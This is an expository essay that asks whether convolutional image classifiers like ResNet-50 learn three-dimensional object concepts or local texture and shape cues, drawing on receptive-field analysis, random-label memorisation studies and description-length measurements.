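# Do convolutional networks learn three-dimensional object concepts, or local shape and texture cues?

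## Image classifiers and what a three-dimensional object concept would be

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "car" or "teapot". Many of the best-known classifiers are convolutional networks, neural networks that apply the same small filters at every position of an image, layer after layer. Such a network has far fewer adjustable numbers than its training photographs have pixels, and some people infer from this that it must have learned what objects are, including their three-dimensional shape. Others hold that it recognises a car by surface patterns and small pieces of outline. The dispute is partly about what the network computes and partly about what counts as a three-dimensional concept.

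### From pixels to a label

A filter is a small grid of numbers, called weights. The network places the grid over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value under it and adds up the products. If the weights on the left of the grid are positive and those on the right are negative, the sum is large at vertical edges where a bright region on the left meets a dark one on the right. The network repeats this calculation across the image and sets negative sums to zero, which produces a map of where the pattern occurs. Each entry in the map is the output, or activation, of one unit. The next layer applies its own filters to these maps, so its units can respond to combinations of edges.

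Using the same filter at every position greatly reduces the number of weights. In *CSC2515 Lecture 6*, a set of teaching slides from the University of Toronto, Grosse gives the example of a 200 × 200 image. A layer of 40,000 units, each with its own 10 × 10 filter, would need 4 million weights, whereas 100 shared filters of that size need 10,000. Because the filters are shared, a headlamp on the left of the picture produces the same response as one on the right, shifted to match its position. Pooling layers then keep only the largest or average activation in each small neighbourhood, which discards some of the exact position.

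Many later experiments use ResNet-50, which He, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). It takes a crop of 224 × 224 pixels. The first layer has 64 filters of 7 × 7 pixels, which move two pixels at a time and produce a grid of 112 × 112 positions. A pooling layer then halves each side of the grid to 56. Sixteen blocks follow in four stages, over which the grid shrinks to 7 × 7 and the number of maps grows to 2048. Each block has three layers, with filters of 1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 1 × 1, and adds its input to their output, so the layers only have to learn a correction to the input (the "residual" of the name). The 48 layers in the blocks, plus the first and last layers of the network, make up the 50 in its name.

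At the top, the network averages each of the 2048 maps over its 49 positions. The last layer computes a score for each of 1000 classes as a weighted sum of these averages, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The averaging has a consequence for shape. Write f_k(p) for the activation of map k at position p, and w_k for the weight that connects map k to the class "car". Leaving aside a constant, the score is

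Σ_k w_k · (1/49) Σ_p f_k(p) = (1/49) Σ_p Σ_k w_k f_k(p).

The right-hand side is the mean of 49 car scores, one for each position. No step after the averaging compares one position with another. If the network uses the arrangement of wheels, doors and roof, some unit before the averaging must respond to that arrangement, and that unit must receive input from a large part of the image.

The region of the image that can affect a unit is its receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width from the filter width k of each layer and the stride s, the number of positions a filter moves at each step:

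r = 1 + Σ_l (k_l − 1) · s_1 · s_2 · … · s_(l−1).

Each layer widens the receptive field by its filter width minus one, multiplied by the product of the strides of all earlier layers. In ResNet-50, the receptive field is 7 pixels wide after the first layer and 11 after the pooling layer. It reaches 35, 99, 291 and 483 pixels after the four stages, assuming that each reduction of the grid happens in the first 1 × 1 layer of a stage. The table in the *receptive field* library also gives 483. Since the crop is 224 pixels wide, units at the top of the last stage can draw on the whole car, so the architecture does not confine ResNet-50 to small parts.

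The pixels in a receptive field do not all affect a unit equally, however. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured how much a unit's activation changes when a single pixel changes slightly. A pixel at the centre reaches the unit by more paths through the layers than a pixel at the edge. In one dimension, with two layers of filters three wide, five pixels reach the top unit, by 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 paths. As layers are added, the distribution of influence approaches a bell curve. Its width grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the full receptive field grows linearly, so the influential region becomes a smaller share of the field. In networks built to check the theory, Luo and colleagues found that this region grew as the number of layers to the power 0.56, against a predicted 0.5. Their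 proof covers simplified networks, mostly with uniform or random weights. They also report that the influential region grows during training, though shortcut connections like those in ResNet-50 make it smaller. The result gives a reason to expect a bias towards small regions at the start of training, but it does not establish that a trained ResNet-50 ignores the outline of a car.

### What the training labels contain

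Training starts from random weights. The network computes probabilities for a batch of 256 photographs, and stochastic gradient descent then changes every weight slightly to make the correct labels more probable. Kaiming He and colleagues ran up to 600,000 of these steps, or about 120 passes through the data.

The data were ImageNet-1k, the thousand-class portion of a much larger collection called ImageNet. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) gathered the photographs from Flickr and other search engines and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to confirm that each one contained the labelled object, as they describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. The training set has 1,281,167 photographs, between 732 and 1300 for each class, and the validation set has another 50,000. A manual check of 1500 test images found only five labelling errors. On the validation photographs,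 with predictions averaged over ten crops, ResNet-50's first answer was wrong for 22.85 per cent of images, and its first five answers all missed the correct label for 6.71 per cent.

A standard classifier learns only from photographs that each carry one label. The label doesn't give depth or viewpoint, and nothing in the data indicates whether two photographs show the same car. Kaiming He and colleagues varied the pictures during training with random crops, changes of scale and colour, and mirror images, but these operations change the flat picture without rotating the car itself.

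### Four kinds of information in a photograph of a car

Suppose the photograph shows a parked car from the front and slightly to one side. A classifier could rely on *texture*, a repeating surface pattern recognisable in a small patch, such as the mesh of the radiator grille or the tread of a tyre. It could rely on *local shape*, the form of a small part or stretch of contour, such as a headlamp or the rim of a wheel. *Global shape* is the car's overall outline and the arrangement of its parts in the image, with a low bonnet in front of a higher cabin and the wheels underneath. *Three-dimensional structure* is the car's form in space, which determines how it looks from any viewpoint and includes parts this photograph does not show, such as the boot and the far door.

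When a car turns, its outline changes but its three-dimensional structure stays the same. As the nose swings towards the camera, the outline goes from long and low to nearly square, and the round wheels narrow into upright bars. A network could store separate outlines for the front, side and rear, and label all three views correctly, without being able to work out the side from the front.

Parts and their arrangement can also vary independently. *Recognition-by-Components* (Biederman, 1987), a theory of how people recognise objects, gives the example of an arc that makes a cup when joined to the side of a cylinder and a pail when joined to the top. The equivalent for a car would be to cut a photograph of it into pieces and shuffle them, which would preserve the grille and headlamps within their pieces but destroy the global shape. Painting the whole silhouette a flat grey would do roughly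 the opposite, removing the grille and headlamps but keeping the outline.

An ordinary photograph of a car shows the grille, the wheel rims and the outline together, and any of them may be enough to pick the right label out of a thousand. A classifier could therefore score highly by relying on any one kind of information, or on a mixture that differs from class to class. The thousand classes in ImageNet-1k include 120 breeds of dog, where coat and muzzle may well separate two classes better than the build of the body does. The background can also help identify the object, since cars tend to stand on roads. The labelled object fills about 36 per cent of the image in an average class, and Russakovsky and colleagues added a separate task of locating objects to test whether algorithms had learned the object itself rather than its surroundings.

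The usual test on fresh photographs does not help much here, because the organisers collected the validation pictures in the same way as the training pictures. A shortcut that works on one set will tend to work on the other. Looking at single units can also mislead. Grosse warns that a unit may detect only the colour red, even though the photographs that activate it most strongly are all of stop signs.

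### What would count as a three-dimensional concept

The most direct test is to show the network a car from a viewpoint that was absent from its training, perhaps from underneath, and see whether it still labels the car correctly. A correct label would be some evidence of a three-dimensional concept, but would not prove it. Photographs on the web show cars from many sides, and a network that had learned a separate appearance for each side could cover the views in between. It might also identify the car from a tyre alone. These strategies are less likely to succeed when the new view is further from all the trained ones. The test is most informative when the experimenter has controlled which views the network was trained on.

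Researchers can also study a network's activations with a probe, a small model trained to read some property from them while the network's weights stay frozen. If a probe can recover how far each point on the car is from the camera, and which direction the surface faces there (the surface normal), then the activations carry information about the visible surface. This would not show that they carry information about the car's hidden side. Some of the depth may also come from regularities of photographs in general, since points low in a street scene are usually closer to the camera.

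A matching test does not require a familiar class. The experimenter takes two views of an object that belongs to none of the thousand classes, perhaps a machine part, and checks whether the network gives similar features to the same physical point in both. This property is called multi-view consistency. A sticker visible in both views would spoil the test, because texture alone could then produce a match.

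The strongest evidence would be a mechanism, a set of units and connections that relates one view of an object to another. A unit that responds if either a "car from the left" unit or a "car from the front" unit is active groups the two views, but doesn't represent how they are related in space. A computation that took features of the front view and a direction of rotation, and produced the features of the side view, would come much closer to representing three-dimensional structure.

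A network can pass some of these tests and fail others. If the activations in its last layers were identical for every view of a car, it would label cars perfectly from all sides, but a probe on those layers could recover nothing about which way a car was facing. The early layers of any network, by contrast, keep most of the information in the pixels, so a sufficiently powerful probe might compute depth from them even though the network itself never does.

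Such results require distinguishing information that is *encoded*, meaning that someone can read it from the activations, from information that is *used*, meaning that changing it changes the network's output. In ResNet-50, information can be encoded without being used. The last layer computes 1000 scores from 2048 averages, so the averages can shift in at least 1048 independent directions without changing any score. If the car's orientation lay along one of these directions, a probe could recover it accurately even though it had no effect on the classification. To find out whether orientation is used, an experimenter has to alter the activations so that the probe's output indicates a different orientation, then check whether the label changes. The result can be hard to interpret because the alteration may also disturb other information.

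### The dispute about human recognition

People are the natural standard of comparison, but psychologists have disagreed for decades about whether people recognise objects by their three-dimensional form. Peissig and Tarr (2006), in *Visual Object Recognition*, trace the modern debate to a theory that David Marr and Keith Nishihara published in 1978. In this theory, the mind represents an object as a hierarchy of simple volumes called generalised cones. A generalised cone is the solid that a cross-section sweeps out as it moves along an axis. The mind encodes the positions of these volumes relative to the object, not the viewer, so recognition should work equally well from any side. Marr and Nishihara offered no experiments to support the theory.

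Biederman gave the idea a more testable form. In his account, people divide an object at its deep concavities into components called geons, such as blocks, cylinders and wedges, of which there are at most 36. Geons differ in a few edge properties, such as whether edges are straight or curved and whether they are parallel, and these properties stay the same under most changes of viewpoint. A car might be a large block with a smaller block on top and cylinders at the sides. Two or three geons in the right arrangement are enough for fast recognition. Colour and texture have a secondary role, although he conjectured that people identify materials without a fixed boundary, such as sand or water, mainly by their surface. Theories of this type, known as structural descriptions, predict that an unfamiliar view of a known object should be as easy to recognise as a familiar one, so long as the same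 parts remain visible.

Experiments from the late 1980s onward found that people have more trouble recognizing objects from unfamiliar viewpoints. Michael Tarr and Steven Pinker taught people to name new shapes at a few orientations, and people responded more slowly and less accurately as the shapes were rotated away from those orientations. Tarr later found the same pattern with solid objects rotated in depth. Heinrich Bülthoff and Shimon Edelman found that people did best on new views between two trained views, worse on views beyond them along the same axis, and worst on rotations about a perpendicular axis. We would expect this ordering if the mind compares the image with stored views. *Image-based object recognition in man, monkey and machine*, by Tarr and Bülthoff, accordingly describes objects as collections of viewpoint-specific local features.

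Recordings from monkeys suggest something similar. Nikos Logothetis and Jon Pauls trained monkeys on wire and blob objects, then recorded from 773 neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, an area involved in object recognition. Of these, 71 responded to particular objects at particular trained views, and only eight responded to an object regardless of view. Long training on still pictures may produce unnaturally view-specific memories, so Michael Booth and Edmund Rolls let monkeys play with the objects in their cages first. They found view-invariant responses in 21 of 153 neurons. Those 21 were enough to tell the objects apart, even across views with no visible features in common. The usual explanation is that such cells pool the responses of many view-specific ones.

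The case against structural descriptions is incomplete. Biederman meant his theory to explain the first, everyday classification of an object, such as telling a car from a chair, but many of the later experiments used bent wires and invented shapes that differ from one another in finer ways. Peissig and Tarr, one of whom is a leading advocate of stored views, concede that it is unclear whether the evidence for views conflicts with structural theories or concerns a different question. That evidence shows that the features depend on viewpoint, but not how the mind relates them to one another.

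If the stored-view account is even partly right, people also recognise objects partly from two-dimensional appearances. A network that mislabels an overturned car could then have a limitation that people share to a lesser degree. To show that the network lacks something people have, researchers would need to ask people to label the same pictures.

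## Theory: counting parameters, pixels and labels

According to the compression argument, a network with far fewer parameters (its weights and other adjustable numbers) than its training photographs have pixels cannot store copies of them. Since it still labels both those photographs and new ones correctly, it must have stored something more compact. The most compact summary of a thousand photographs of cars is whatever they have in common, which is a kind of solid object seen from different sides. Storing the solid form once and deriving the views from it would take fewer parameters than storing every view separately. On this account, a shortage of parameters pushes training towards three-dimensional structure.

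A looser version appears in online discussions of machine learning. In one, a commenter wrote that a network with many parameters can memorise a small training set and then fail on everything else, while a smaller one is "forced to learn the underlying structure". Others replied that measurements contradict this classical intuition, since larger language models usually predict new text better even when the training set stays the same size. One of them cited double descent, in which error on new data falls as networks grow, rises around the size at which they can just fit the training set, and then falls again.

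The reply undermines the idea that networks generalise because they are small, but it does not show that large networks fail to learn structure. It measures size by comparing parameters with training examples rather than pixels. ResNet-50 is large by that measure, with about 20 parameters for every training photograph.

### The arithmetic for ResNet-50

ResNet-50 has about 25.6 million parameters. ImageNet-1k has 1,281,167 training photographs. Cropped to 224 × 224, each photograph has 50,176 pixels, for a total of 64 billion. Every pixel has a red, green and blue value, so the training set contains 193 billion numbers, or about 7,500 for each parameter.

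Comparing bits is fairer, because a parameter usually takes more memory than a colour value. At 8 bits per colour value, the photographs come to 1.54 trillion bits. At 32 bits per parameter, the network comes to 819 million bits, enough for about 680 uncompressed photographs if it held nothing else. Photographs compress well because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, but even after tenfold compression they would be 190 times too large for the network to store, so this part of the argument is sound.

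Training requires the network to predict each photograph's label, not to reproduce the photograph. Picking one class out of a thousand takes log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits, so all the labels together come to about 12.8 million bits, or half a bit per parameter. The network receives the photograph again as input whenever it has to label it, so it only needs to store enough information to tell that photograph from the others and attach the right label.

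Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, prove how little this can take. A network with two layers and 2n + d weights can give any labels at all to n distinct images of d values each. For an image x, it computes

c(x) = Σ_j w_j · max(a·x − b_j, 0).

The vector a has d weights and turns each photograph x into a single number, a·x. Almost any choice of a gives each photograph a different number, so the photographs can be sorted from smallest to largest. Each of the n units has a threshold b_j just below the number of one photograph, so the first photograph activates only the first unit, the second activates the first two, and so on. The designer chooses w_1 to give the first photograph its label, then w_2 to correct the output for the second, and continues in order through the last photograph.

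For ImageNet-1k this takes 2.7 million weights, about a tenth of what ResNet-50 has. The resulting network would label every training photograph correctly, but a·x is an arbitrary weighted sum of pixel values, unrelated to cars. The proof establishes only that suitable weights exist. They might have to be extremely precise, and gradient descent might never find them.

### Training on random labels

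Zhang and colleagues tested whether ordinary training can find such solutions. They took CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and replaced every label with one drawn at random. Each photograph kept its random label throughout training, so a particular frog might always be labelled a truck. Because no pattern connected the pictures with the labels, a network could only get the labels right by memorising them.

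A small version of the convolutional network Inception, with 1.65 million parameters, reached 100 per cent accuracy on the random training labels. On new photographs it scored 9.78 per cent, about the same as guessing among ten classes. When trained on the true labels with the same settings, it scored 100 per cent in training and 85.75 per cent on new photographs. Memorising the random labels took only slightly longer than learning the true ones.

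The researchers also shuffled the pixels, first in the same way for every image and then differently for each, and finally replaced the images with random noise. Inception still fitted the training labels perfectly. It began to fit the noise sooner than it fitted real photographs with random labels, perhaps because noise images differ from one another more than photographs of the same kind of object do.

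These results are a counterexample to the argument from size. The network received crops of 28 × 28 pixels, so the training set had 118 million colour values, about 71 for each parameter. The network was far too small to store the pictures, but it reproduced every label even though the labels had no relation to the pictures.

The result largely holds at the scale of ImageNet-1k. Zhang and colleagues trained Inception V3, a larger network, on the full dataset with random labels, without adjusting the settings for the new task. It learned 95.20 per cent of the training labels and scored 0.11 per cent on new photographs, where chance is 0.1 per cent. With true labels, the figures were 99.53 and 59.80 per cent. Dropout and weight decay, which are meant to discourage memorising, lowered accuracy on the random training labels only to 91.18 per cent. Random labels cannot be predicted from anything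 else, so even allowing for the errors, the parameters in the best run must have held at least 11.8 million bits about them.

These random-label runs were easier than normal training in one respect, because they left out the random crops and mirror images that ResNet-50's designers used. In *Déjà Vu*, Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2018) measured the effect of such variation by training small convolutional networks to tell whether a picture belonged to an arbitrary set drawn from 15 million tiny images. A network with 300,000 parameters could identify 20,000 pictures with 90 per cent accuracy, but only 10,000 when each picture came in 18 versions, mirrored or shifted by a pixel. Variation therefore halved the number without preventing memorisation, although larger shifts would presumably reduce it further.

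The same experiment suggests how little a network has to retain about each picture. Specifying n pictures out of N takes about n log₂(N/n) + n/ln 2 bits. For 20,000 pictures out of 15 million, this is 220,000 bits, or 11 bits per picture, whereas the pixels of one 32 × 32 colour picture take 24,576 bits.

A perfect score on the training photographs is therefore no evidence that a network has found structure. But accuracy on new photographs was 85.75 per cent after training on true labels and 9.78 per cent after training on random ones, which is good evidence that a network trained on true labels does much more than memorise them. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all the labels, while accuracy on new photographs fell steadily as the random share grew. A network can evidently generalise from the true labels and memorise the random ones.

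### How many bits a parameter can store

The random-label runs give a minimum for what a network can store. The oldest estimate of the maximum is for a single layer with d weights that gives yes-or-no answers. As Sablayrolles and colleagues explain, the physicist David MacKay showed that such a layer can almost always fit up to 2d random answers and almost never more, or 2 bits per parameter.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the capacity of small language models. They trained transformers, the architecture behind most such models, on sequences of randomly chosen tokens (the units of text a language model reads). The information in such a data set is known exactly. Each token from a vocabulary of 2048 carries 11 bits, so a sequence of 64 tokens contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits. They then calculated how many bits were needed to encode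 the sequences using the trained model's predictions, and counted the saving as memorised. As the data set grew, the saving rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the memory for each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so the 819 million bits calculated above greatly overstate what ResNet-50 could store through training.

Other measurements give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares the 3.6 bits with an earlier estimate by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, who found about 2 bits per parameter when transformers learned invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the method of Morris and colleagues to random labels, using a different family of transformers, and measured 0.78 bits per parameter.

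If these figures held for ResNet-50, it could store between 20 million and 92 million bits. The labels would fit at either end of that range, but the photographs would need more than ten thousand times as much space. The figures are only a rough guide, because a convolutional network uses each filter at every position, and its training varies the pictures and may stop long before the network reaches capacity. Even after Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps, the models with the two largest data sets in one comparison had not reached capacity.

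In *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) measured how many labelled images a network can fit. They trained a network on a small sample, checked that it got every label right, and repeated this from scratch with larger samples until the network failed. On 20 million synthetic photographs in ten classes, convolutional networks could fit more correctly labelled images than they had parameters, but far fewer randomly labelled ones. A network that can fit more true labels than random ones must be using something the images of a class share, and the size of this gap predicted how well networks did on new images. Convolutional networks also needed fewer parameters per random label than fully connected networks or vision transformers, so some of their efficiency is unrelated to recognising objects.

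The work on language models also provides the best modern case that limited capacity forces a model to generalise. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised individual passages until the data exceeded their capacity. Beyond that point, the models retained less about each passage and predicted new text better. Morris and colleagues suggest one possible explanation, that a full model has to share information between examples to save capacity.

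A language model has to predict the text itself, so enough text will fill its capacity. A network trained to predict pixels would be in a similar position, but a classifier only has to predict labels. At 3.6 bits per parameter, ResNet-50 could store the labels of about 9 million photographs, seven times as many as ImageNet-1k provides. Even at 0.78 bits, it could store 2 million. ResNet-50 generalises well after training on 1.28 million, so a lack of capacity is unlikely to be the reason it generalises.

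### Regular examples first

If networks have room to memorise every label, something other than limited capacity must lead them to generalise. One candidate is the order in which they learn. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a two-layer network for a single pass through the data, repeated this from 100 random starting points, and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1000 examples. The network classified some real images correctly in almost every run and others wrongly in almost every run. When the images were pure noise, the differences between examples were no larger than chance would produce. If the network memorised its examples one by one, we would not expect some real images to be consistently easier than others.

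Arpit and colleagues then gave CIFAR-10 a mixture of true and random labels. Accuracy on new photographs peaked before the network had fitted most of the training labels, then fell as the network fitted the random ones. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, could greatly reduce the fit to random labels with little loss of accuracy on real data.

The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) offers an explanation. Training examples that share a pattern change the network's weights in similar directions, so their effects add up, while the effects of examples with random labels conflict and largely cancel out. The network therefore learns the shared pattern quickly and the exceptions later. This is plausible, but *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) points out that Arpit and colleagues observed the effect without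 explaining it rigorously. Arpit and colleagues also used small images in their experiments, of digits and of the CIFAR-10 classes.

Nothing in this account favours three-dimensional structure. The network first learns patterns that many images share and that it can easily express, which would include the mesh of a radiator grille and the rim of a wheel. A solid form that explains every view of a car might be a more economical summary, but once the network can label cars correctly from their grilles and wheels, little in its training pushes it to learn that form.

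Networks can learn some structure even when the labels carry no information. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) trained networks on randomly labelled photographs, then retrained them on different photographs with either random or true labels. With both kinds of label, the retrained networks often learned faster than networks trained from scratch, even after the researchers had scaled the weights back to their original overall size.

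Much of the benefit came from the early filters. Small patches of photographs vary in characteristic ways, for example from light on one side to dark on the other, and the main directions of variation are called principal components. Maennel and colleagues proved, for idealised data, that training on random labels aligns the first layer's filters with these components on average, and they observed the same alignment with real photographs. In a simple network, starting with random filters that had the same statistics as the trained ones reproduced nearly all of the benefit. In some set-ups the later layers slowed the second round of training, because they became so specialised to the first set of labels that many units stopped responding to new images.

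The argument from compression is right that a network can learn regularities it was not explicitly trained to find. In this case the regularities were in small patches, and they appeared without any information about which photographs showed the same kind of object. Orderly-looking filters in a trained classifier are therefore weak evidence that it has learned about objects.

### Memorising rare photographs

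Real training also mixes general patterns with memorised cases, and this has been measured in ResNet-50 itself. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, define how far training memorises the label y of a photograph x as

the probability of answering y for x after training with x, minus the probability after training without x.

A score near 0 means that the network labels the photograph correctly even without training on it, and a score near 1 means that it does so only after training on it. To avoid retraining the network separately for each of more than a million photographs, they trained 2000 copies, each on a random 70 per cent of ImageNet-1k. For each photograph, they compared the copies trained on it with those that were not.

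About 32 per cent of the training photographs had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more. Some of these had wrong or ambiguous labels, and others were unusual examples of their class. Removing them all from training lowered accuracy on new photographs by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points when the same number were removed at random. This modest difference is evidence against the idea that memorising only hinders generalisation, since removing the memorised photographs should then have reduced accuracy less than removing random ones.

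Feldman and Zhang explain this by the many rare varieties within a class. A class might include one common type of photograph and hundreds of unusual types, each with only one or two examples in the training set. Training cannot distinguish a mistake from the only example of a rare type, so the network does better by memorising both. To test this, they looked for pairs in which memorising a training photograph noticeably raised accuracy on a particular test photograph. They found 1641 pairs in ImageNet-1k, involving 1462 test photographs, of which 1298 depended strongly on a single training photograph. The strongest pairs were nearly always duplicates or pictures from the same session, but most of the others were different pictures that looked very much alike.

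These test photographs make up only 2.92 per cent of the test set, so they account for little of ResNet-50's accuracy. But they illustrate how a network could label an object correctly from an unusual viewpoint without representing the object's three-dimensional structure. If one training photograph showed a car from underneath, the network could label a similar test photograph by memorising that one. Feldman and Zhang did not sort their pairs by viewpoint, so we don't know how often this happens.

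The memorising is also hard to locate. Feldman and Zhang trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, then kept its lower layers fixed and retrained only the last layer on random selections of the data. Only 38 training photographs had a score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. Most of the memorising evidently took place before the last layer, in the layers that also compute the general features.

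### What the count rules out

Comparing parameters with pixels shows that ResNet-50 cannot store copies of all its training photographs. It does not rule out a table of memorised labels, which would take up much less space. But such a table would do no better than chance on new photographs, and ResNet-50's first guess is correct for about 77 per cent of them. The network must therefore have learned something that photographs of the same class share.

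The count doesn't show which kind of information the network learns. Texture, local shape, global shape and three-dimensional structure are all shared within classes to some degree, and all take far less space to store than the pixels. An argument for one of them on grounds of economy would have to show that it allows the shortest description of the labels, not the pixels.

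## Theory: the shortest description of the labels

In a better version of the compression argument, a network that labels new photographs correctly must have found a regularity. Anyone who knows that regularity can transmit the labels in fewer bits, so the network shortens the description of the labels. If the solid form of each object gives the shortest description of all, then a network that describes the labels briefly enough has probably found that form. The first part of this argument is sound, and researchers have measured how short the descriptions are. The last step assumes that three-dimensional form does give the shortest description, which is much harder to defend.

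### Sending the labels one at a time

The description length of a dataset is the number of bits needed to transmit it, including the bits for any model that helps to predict it. For labels, the sender has the photographs and the labels, and the receiver has only the photographs. If both have the same trained network, and the network gives probability p to the correct label, the sender can transmit that label in −log₂ p bits. A label with a probability of one half takes 1 bit, and a label with a probability of one eighth takes 3 bits. Ordinary training reduces the total of these bits over all photographs, though the units may differ.

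The receiver does not have the trained network at the start, however, and the weights are expensive to send. At 32 bits each, ResNet-50's parameters take up 64 times as many bits as the ImageNet-1k labels themselves. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, avoid this cost with the prequential code. The sender and receiver begin with identical untrained networks and agree on a training procedure, including its random numbers. The sender transmits the first label using the untrained network's probabilities. Both then train their copies on the first photograph and its label, which keeps the copies identical, and the sender uses the updated network to transmit the second label. They continue in this way to the end, without ever sending the weights. The total is

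L = L(M) − Σ_t log₂ p(y_t | x_t and all earlier photographs and labels),

where x_t is photograph number t and y_t is its label. L(M) covers everything the two must agree on beforehand, such as the architecture and the training procedure. As *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024) points out, L(M) can be no larger than the source code of the training program and its supporting libraries, and it hardly matters when two methods differ by a few lines of code.

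Suppose there are four classes (car, teapot, dog and chair) and five photographs. With invented probabilities, the costs might be as follows.

| Photograph | Correct label | Probability of that label | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | car | 1/4 | 2.00 |
| 2 | teapot | 1/8 | 3.00 |
| 3 | car | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 4 | teapot | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 5 | car | 4/5 | 0.32 |

The untrained network gives every class the same probability. Training on one car raises the probability of "car" for the next photograph, which is a teapot, so the label "teapot" takes more bits to send. After that, the network begins to distinguish cars from teapots. The five labels take 7.32 bits in total, compared with 10 bits at 2 bits each.

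Memorising a label does not shorten its code, because the sender transmits each label before either network trains on it. This gives the prequential code an advantage over accuracy on the training photographs, which can be perfect even for random labels. Blier and Ollivier prove that no method can compress random labels appreciably, since there are far fewer short messages than possible sequences of labels. For 50,000 random labels in ten classes, the chance of saving more than 21 bits is less than one in a million.

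### Measured description lengths

Retraining after every photograph would take too long, so Blier and Ollivier sent the labels in blocks and retrained the network between blocks on everything sent so far. For MNIST, which has 60,000 small pictures of handwritten digits, sending the labels without a model takes log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits each, and 199,000 bits in all. With an eight-layer convolutional network, the prequential code took 4,100 bits, about 2 per cent of that. For CIFAR-10, the best network reduced 166,000 bits to 45,300, or 0.9 bits per label. The network predicted new labels better than chance after about 1,000 photographs, but the total number of bits sent fell below the number needed without a model only after 5,000.

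They also tried variational learning, which treats each weight as a range of possible values and explicitly minimises a description length. It gave 22,200 bits for MNIST and 89,000 for CIFAR-10, far more than ordinary training. Evidently, a network can give a short description without being explicitly trained to compress.

In *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022) measured how many bits it takes to describe the labels of ImageNet-1k. They trained one network continuously, mixing each new batch of photographs with earlier ones. The labels took 12.8 million bits without a model and 2.8 million with a carefully tuned ResNet-50 (converted from nats, at about 1.44 bits per nat). An earlier measurement with the same architecture had given 4.8 million. The 2.8 million figure comes to 2.2 bits per label, about what it takes to choose between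 four or five equally likely classes instead of a thousand.

Larger networks gave shorter descriptions. When Bornschein and colleagues chose the training settings by random search, the labels took 3.4 million bits with ResNet-34, 3.2 million with ResNet-50 and 2.8 million with ResNet-101. On CIFAR-100, narrowing a different network increased the description length from the start of the sequence. In the original compression argument, a shortage of parameters forces the network to find structure, but here networks with more parameters found it sooner.

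In another experiment, Bornschein and colleagues made pictures by overlaying three handwritten digits, one red, one green and one blue. The label was always the red digit. They trained one network on the red channel alone, another on red and green, and a third on all three. After 100,000 pictures the networks predicted almost equally well, but the red-only network's description of the labels was about 430 bits shorter. Most of that difference arose during the first 2,000 pictures, while the other networks were still learning to ignore the irrelevant digits. Comparing description lengths can therefore show which information a label depends on, but it requires a separate model for each candidate. The same method could in principle compare a model that receives only texture with one that receives only outlines. ResNet-50 receives both, so its description length of 2.8 million bits does not distinguish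 their contributions.

### Separating structure from noise

A description length combines what the network had to learn with what it still cannot predict after learning. Blier and Ollivier suggest comparing the total prequential code length with the code length of the same labels under the final network. The difference is the extra length needed when coding starts without the trained weights, and they interpret it as the information about the data that the weights contain.

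Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, develop a general measure of this kind. They consider all programs that can assign probabilities to the data within a fixed running time, and choose the program P with the smallest value of

|P| + the expected value of −log₂ P(data),

where |P| is the length of the program in bits. The *epiplexity* of the data is the length of the chosen program. The second term is the randomness that remains for an observer with that much computing time. The time limit matters because data can look random even when a short program produced them. The output of a good pseudorandom number generator has almost no epiplexity, since no fast program can predict it. To estimate epiplexity in practice, one can plot the network's loss as it learns and take the area between the curve and its final level.

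The figures for ResNet-50 give a rough estimate of epiplexity. The tuned network's final loss on test photographs was 1.53 bits per label. At that rate, encoding all the training labels would have taken 1.96 million bits instead of 2.78 million. The difference is about 0.8 million bits (100 kilobytes), or one bit for every 31 parameters. This estimate is probably too high, because a network that learns slowly has a larger area under its loss curve even if it learns nothing extra. Epiplexity measures the amount of structure, not its kind, so 100 kilobytes could hold a catalogue of textures or a set of simple solids.

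### Guarantees from compressed networks

The link between short descriptions and new photographs also works in the other direction. If a network has a short description and fits its training photographs well, mathematics can guarantee something about its accuracy on new ones. Suppose someone fixes a code for networks before seeing the data. At most 2^ℓ networks can have descriptions of exactly ℓ bits. Any one poor network might score well on n photographs by luck, but the chance shrinks exponentially as n grows. Adding up these chances over all 2^ℓ networks gives the following bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

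error on new photographs ≤ training error + √((ℓ ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

Few networks can be described in a small number of bits, so there are few chances for one of them to fit the training data by luck. This makes such a network's training error a better guide to its true error.

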